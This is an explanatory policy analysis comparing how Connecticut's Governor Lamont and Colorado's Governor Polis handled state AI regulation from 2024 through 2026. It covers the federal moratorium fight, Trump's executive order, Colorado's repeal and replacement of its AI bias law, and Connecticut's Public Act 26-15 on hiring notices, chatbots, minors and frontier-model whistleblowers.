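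Maroney was just as doubtful the next January. "Based on past precedent, there will not be a national standard," he said, noting how little Congress had done since 1998, when it passed a children's online privacy law. The White House published a national AI framework in March 2026, but some policy experts called it "empty", and its future in Congress was uncertain. That September, Connecticut's attorney general and 25 others were still asking Congress for comprehensive rules, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026).

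A federal standard could still be a good idea, but preferring one in 2025 amounted to preferring no new rules for the time being. Lamont could defend that choice if existing law was as strong as he said, but his case would then rest on existing law rather than on coordination.

### The moratorium and Trump's order

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill containing the moratorium, which would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The House had added an exemption for laws with criminal provisions. The moratorium was close to pure preemption because it included no federal rules to replace the state laws. MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025) concluded that the moratorium would probably have blocked even the disclosure duties left in SB 2 (2025), though many of the bill's programs to promote AI would have survived.

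Members of both parties opposed the proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. Attorneys general of 40 states and territories signed a letter against it, PBS reported, and 17 Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders in June. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1. In Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025), Maroney said that the moratorium would have left working families without proper oversight while AI "changes everything".

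Lamont has no known position on the moratorium. His remark about fifty states being "insane" appeared in a WSHU story about the proposal, but the story did not report his view of it. His complaint about the patchwork fits the sponsors' reasoning, but he also asked for federal guardrails, and the moratorium contained none.

Congress declined for a second time to include a moratorium on state AI laws before approving the annual defense bill, according to the law firm Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard — not 50 discordant state ones", which is close to Lamont's phrasing. But only Congress can override state law; a president cannot do so by executive order, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National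 Policy Framework"* (2025).

Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold leftover broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Gowri Ramachandran of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told CT Mirror that many of the order's provisions "don't actually do that much" and that state AI laws were probably on solid legal ground. The order could still discourage a small state from regulating AI if it does not want to pay for a lawsuit or risk losing federal money.

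Connecticut's legislators responded at once. Looney said the state would press ahead. Maroney said he had already met with a couple of dozen state legislators who planned to proceed (Whitford, 2025, *Trump order against US state AI laws leaves opening for pushback*). He and Duff were among 84 legislators from 25 states who signed a letter condemning the order (Eng, 2025, *CT state legislators sign multistate letter condemning Trump order on artificial intelligence*).

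Democratic governors were quieter, according to Truthout's *Why Are Dem Governors Staying Silent About Trump's Attack* (2025). One exception was Phil Murphy of New Jersey, who said the next day that the order "violates states' rights" (Office of Governor Phil Murphy, *Statement by Governor Murphy on the Trump Administration's Executive Order*, 2025). No similar statement from Lamont is known. In January his spokesman said only that the governor would prioritize safety and education while the federal landscape "continues to evolve". Lamont came closest to taking a position on the order in an interview that month, when he opposed its central aim of keeping states from acting.

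### Lamont's efforts with other governors

Lamont told the Hartford Business Journal that Connecticut was discussing a coordinated approach with other states, including Massachusetts and California. In 2024 he suggested working with "all the other governors". There is no public record of a joint bill, a signed agreement or a governors' group on AI rules resulting from the talks or the suggestion.

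Lamont has joined such efforts on other subjects. In October 2025 he helped start an alliance to coordinate responses to health threats across state lines (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont and 14 Other Governors Launch Governors Public Health Alliance*, 2025). In June 2026 Connecticut joined several states in a partnership with a new nonprofit, but its purpose was job growth in the technology economy, not common rules for AI (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Announces Connecticut Partnering in RAISE US Initiative*, 2026).

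## Polis signed and Lamont refused: the two governors compared through 2026

Colorado Governor Jared Polis shared most of Lamont's worries about state AI laws but signed one anyway. Polis, also a Democrat, had built internet companies in the late 1990s before entering politics. Colorado's legislature passed the bill, SB 24-205, on May 8, 2024, the last day of its session and one day after news of Lamont's veto threat.

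Officials in both administrations had resisted such a law. According to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), Rodriguez and Maroney had worked to write identical bills that other states could copy, and Polis's administration was among those urging Rodriguez to settle for a task force instead. After Lamont's threat, Rodriguez had to either drop his bill or go alone, and he went ahead. No House leader in Colorado held the bill back, as Ritter had in Connecticut, so Polis had to decide whether to sign it, a decision Lamont never had to make.

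### Polis's signing letter

Polis signed SB 24-205 on May 17, ten days after the report of Lamont's threat. He held no ceremony for it, although he held one that day for a bill on invertebrates and rare plants. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colo. Gov. Polis Takes Action on Bills* (2024), he vetoed six bills that day, so he was willing to use the veto.

Polis told lawmakers in a letter that he was signing "with reservations". He wrote that the law created "a complex compliance regime" with only narrow exceptions for small deployers, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. He also feared that regulation "in a patchwork across the country" would hold back innovation and competition, The Colorado Sun reported. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, which is hostile to the law, remarks that the letter could have passed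 for a veto notice.

Polis raised one objection that was more specific than anything Lamont is known to have said. He wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while SB 24-205 regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* quotes his request that lawmakers reexamine the idea. But Polis overstated the difference, since existing law already covers some unintended bias and SB 24-205 covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact.

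Polis preferred a federal law that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens". If Congress did not act, he wanted the legislature to send him evidence-based amendments, JD Supra's *Colorado's First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* reports. The Hill reports that he urged the sponsors to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect.

| | Lamont in 2024 | Polis in 2024 |
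|---|---|---|
| Objection | Burdensome rules would send startups elsewhere, states would diverge, and Connecticut would be first | Compliance would burden a growing industry, states would diverge, and the law disregarded intent |
| Remedy | Congress, or many states together | A federal law overriding state laws, with amendments in the meantime |
| Decision | Threatened a veto, and the bill died | Signed the bill |
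| Reason given | AI was moving fast and the state should not stifle it | The safeguards, limits and long delay were adequate |

In principle, Polis was the more hostile of the two to state regulation, since Lamont still left room for states to act together.

### Did the delay make the difference?

Polis relied heavily on the delay before the law took effect. In his letter, he listed the "long timeline for implementation" among the features that made the bill acceptable, and he had told reporters earlier that month that it left "ample time" for improvements.

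Lamont would have had as much time. The version of SB 2 (2024) that the Connecticut Senate passed was also due to start on February 1, 2026, and Connecticut's legislature would also have met in 2025. If 21 months made Colorado's bill safe to sign, the same delay should have made Connecticut's bill safe too.

Lamont could answer that a delay helps only if lawmakers use it. A governor can stop a bill by threatening to veto it, but once he has signed it, he needs a majority in both chambers to change it. Colorado's experience in 2025 supports this concern.

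The two men also differed on what signing a bill would accomplish. Polis hoped his signature would further the conversation, "especially at the national level", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). In a June 13 open letter, State of Colorado (2024), Polis, Attorney General Weiser and Rodriguez said they wanted to show federal policymakers that states were interested in a national framework, not to create "one of 50 distinct regulatory frameworks". Lamont thought a Connecticut law would add to the patchwork, while Polis saw Colorado's as a way to press Congress to end it, though Congress did not respond as he hoped.

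The difference may also have been partly procedural. Lamont only had to threaten a veto, while Polis would have had to veto a bill that was a priority of his own party's Senate leader and had passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22.

### Two years of revision in Colorado

In the June letter, less than four weeks after Polis signed SB 24-205, the three officials proposed undoing much of the law. They wanted to narrow its definition of AI to the most high-risk systems, and to regulate developers rather than smaller companies that use other firms' software. They also wanted to replace "a proactive disclosure regime" with investigations after the fact. A rejected applicant would have appealed to the attorney general instead of the employer. They were open to delaying the law to align it with other states' rules.

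Lawmakers did not agree on changes in 2025. That year's main attempt, SB 318, would have postponed the law to 2027, narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination and removed some reporting duties. It would also have exempted businesses with less than $10 million in investment and less than $5 million in revenue, according to the Reason Foundation. Lawmakers shelved the bill in May.

Polis also supported the moratorium, on which Lamont has no known position. Polis's office told the Reason Foundation that he was "supportive of pre-empting state law for several years" so that Congress could write a national law. The moratorium would probably have suspended the law he had signed a year earlier. His support for it was consistent with his signing letter, but it shows that his signature was at most a weak endorsement of state regulation.

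In an August 2025 special session, lawmakers moved the start date to June 30, 2026 (Werner, *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, 2024, later updated). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, then challenged the law in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case. Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the department objected to a provision on diversity, equity and inclusion. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

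Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced SB 26-189 four days later. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, 13 days after its introduction, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Rodriguez had come to see the original as "pretty aggressive" and said, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," according to CBS News (2026).

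### What the replacement dropped and kept

Under SB 26-189, companies no longer have to look for algorithmic discrimination or take steps against it. Bloomberg Government notes that the bias audit requirements are gone, and the legislature's summary lists no duty of reasonable care, risk management policy or annual impact assessment. The new law also drops the category of high-risk systems and instead covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

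However, many of the original duties to inform people survived. The software company must still document its screening tool's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. The manufacturer must tell applicants at its Denver plant that it uses the tool. If the tool contributes to a rejection, the manufacturer has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review". A woman whose score the tool lowered because of a real career gap could therefore ask a person to reconsider. The final version of SB 2 (2025) would not have let her do that.

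Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must give companies 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible. The law also sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers when someone sues under existing discrimination law. Holland & Knight (2026) report that it voids contract clauses that would make another company, such as the software developer, pay for a firm's own discriminatory use of the technology.

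The replacement law differed somewhat from the one Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had outlined in June 2024. They had wanted to move away from proactive disclosure, but the new law consists largely of disclosure requirements. They had also wanted appeals to go to the attorney general, but the manufacturer still has to review its own decisions. Polis got a law with lighter duties, but it still regulates companies that use AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as lighter but still broad in scope.

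SB 26-189 is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine cautioned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

### The Connecticut deal of 2026

Lamont began 2026 with AI-related bills of his own, including HB 5037, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Promoting the Safety of Minors on Social Media Platforms* (2026), and SB 86, which contained a sandbox like the one he had proposed in 2025. Maroney had his own bill, SB 5, and Attorney General William Tong backed many of its ideas early in the session.

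Maroney and Lamont then made a deal. Maroney's rewritten SB 5 included parts of both of the governor's bills, so Lamont could no longer block Maroney's proposals without losing some of his own, as CT Mirror (2026) reported. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 4 on April 21, and the House passed it 131 to 17 on May 1. Several House Republicans said the changes had met their concerns about small businesses. Representative Tina Courpas of Greenwich still worried about competing with other states, much as Lamont had.

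The Senate had also passed SB 2 (2025) by 32 to 4, and support there was no greater in 2026. But this time Lamont backed the bill, so the House voted on it.

Lamont signed the bill on May 27, according to the official bill history, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), and announced it on June 2. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracking service, dates the signature to May 11, but that is the day the bill received its public act number, and it did not reach the governor until May 14.

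### What Public Act 26-15 requires

The hiring rules are the main remnant of Maroney's earlier bills. From October 1, 2027, the act will require the manufacturer to give job applicants written notice before it makes a decision. The notice must name the screening tool and explain its purpose, what personal data it assesses and where that data comes from. The software company must supply the information needed for the notice. The rules also cover decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal, but not loans, housing, insurance or health care. They do not give rejected applicants a right to an explanation, to correct their data or to appeal.

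Under the act, an employer also cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by pointing to its use of an automated tool. This rule closely resembles the one in Lamont's failed SB 1249 but applies only to employment. The state's human rights commission or a court may consider whether and how well the employer tested for bias, and what it did about the results. Employers therefore have a reason but no duty to test their tools. Unlike under SB 1249, applicants will know that an employer is using such a tool.

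Law firms disagree about whether the act requires companies to carry out risk assessments. The text requires impact assessments from state agencies that buy AI, but not from private companies. The closest provision for companies is a voluntary pilot program in which up to five independent organizations may check whether AI models meet safety standards. Connecticut therefore requires its own agencies to do something like what Maroney had wanted businesses to do.

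Much of the act concerns children and chatbots. From January 2027, operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a relationship with the user, must try to detect signs of suicide risk and refer users to help. They must take steps to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human. If they know or have reason to believe a user is a minor, they must guard against romantic interaction and tactics such as feigned loneliness when the child tries to leave. From 2028, social media companies will need a parent's consent to show a minor a personalized feed, and such feeds will be limited to an hour a day by default.

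The act also requires large image, audio and video generators to mark their output, and employers to say whether mass layoffs are related to AI or other technological change. According to Lamont's announcement, the act "establishes an AI regulatory sandbox program", but its text only requires a plan for one, with recommendations due by January 2028.

### Did Lamont change his mind?

In 2025, Lamont used children's online safety as his example of why states should not each write their own rules. In 2026, he signed a Connecticut law on that subject. "We can no longer wait for Washington, D.C. to do the right thing," he said in the announcement, adding that it was time "for the states to take action" (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). He also accepted a disclosure duty for private companies in hiring, after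 refusing a 2025 bill that consisted mainly of disclosure requirements.

But the act can also be read as consistent with his earlier position. It contains no duty of reasonable care and no impact assessments for businesses, and its notices cover employment rather than the full range of consequential decisions. That fits the light guardrails he had asked for in January. His remark about waiting referred to tools that affect children, so he was not conceding that Maroney had been right about hiring or lending. He said the act struck "a good balance" between protecting children, treating workers fairly and promoting innovation.

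The provisions on frontier models, the most powerful AI systems, do not fit this reading well. They cover developers that do business in Connecticut and train a model, or intend to train one, using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes these rules as whistleblower protections.

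They have nothing to do with children or job applicants, and if patchworks were Lamont's main concern, a national standard would be the obvious place for them. He nevertheless agreed that a small state could regulate the largest AI companies before Congress did. He could reply that they cost startups almost nothing, because few startups train models on that scale, and that the maximum penalty is only $1,000 per violation. The act also creates a working group that must propose legislation on general-purpose AI models, so the state must consider more rules but need not pass them.

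The best explanation is that Lamont dropped his argument that Connecticut should wait for Congress or a formal agreement among states, but still did not accept a state law that required private companies to assess their systems for bias or held them responsible for failing to prevent it.

### What each choice bought

The law Polis signed in 2024 never took effect, and it led to two years of uncertainty and a federal lawsuit. Companies that prepared early for its impact assessments wasted some of that work. Connecticut could well have had the same trouble if SB 2 (2024) had become law. Rodriguez's admission that he was ahead of his time somewhat supports Lamont's caution.

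But SB 24-205 also gave supporters of regulation more leverage. If negotiations in Colorado failed, a strict law was due to take effect, so industry had a reason to accept a milder one. In Connecticut, failure meant no law at all, so Maroney had a reason to accept whatever Lamont would sign. This may help explain why Colorado's replacement gives a rejected applicant an explanation and a human review, while Public Act 26-15 gives her only a notice before the decision. That leverage was limited, however, because the court had already blocked enforcement of SB 24-205 when lawmakers introduced the replacement. Connecticut also shows that a compromise can win broad support without a stricter law already in place.

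Connecticut avoided having to rewrite a law, and its applicants lost less time than the two-year wait suggests, because no one in Colorado received a notice under SB 24-205 either. If both new laws start on schedule, Colorado's notices will begin only nine months before Connecticut's. The laws differ more in what rejected applicants can do and in which decisions they cover, since only Colorado's applies to loans, housing and health care.

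The two states also lost most of the uniformity that SB 2 (2024) and SB 24-205 would have given them. Their new laws define the technology in nearly the same words, as a system that processes personal data to produce outputs such as rankings and scores, but they impose different duties. By late 2027 the manufacturer will have to send its Hartford applicants a notice that names the tool and its data sources, and run a separate process in Denver for explanations, corrections and human review.
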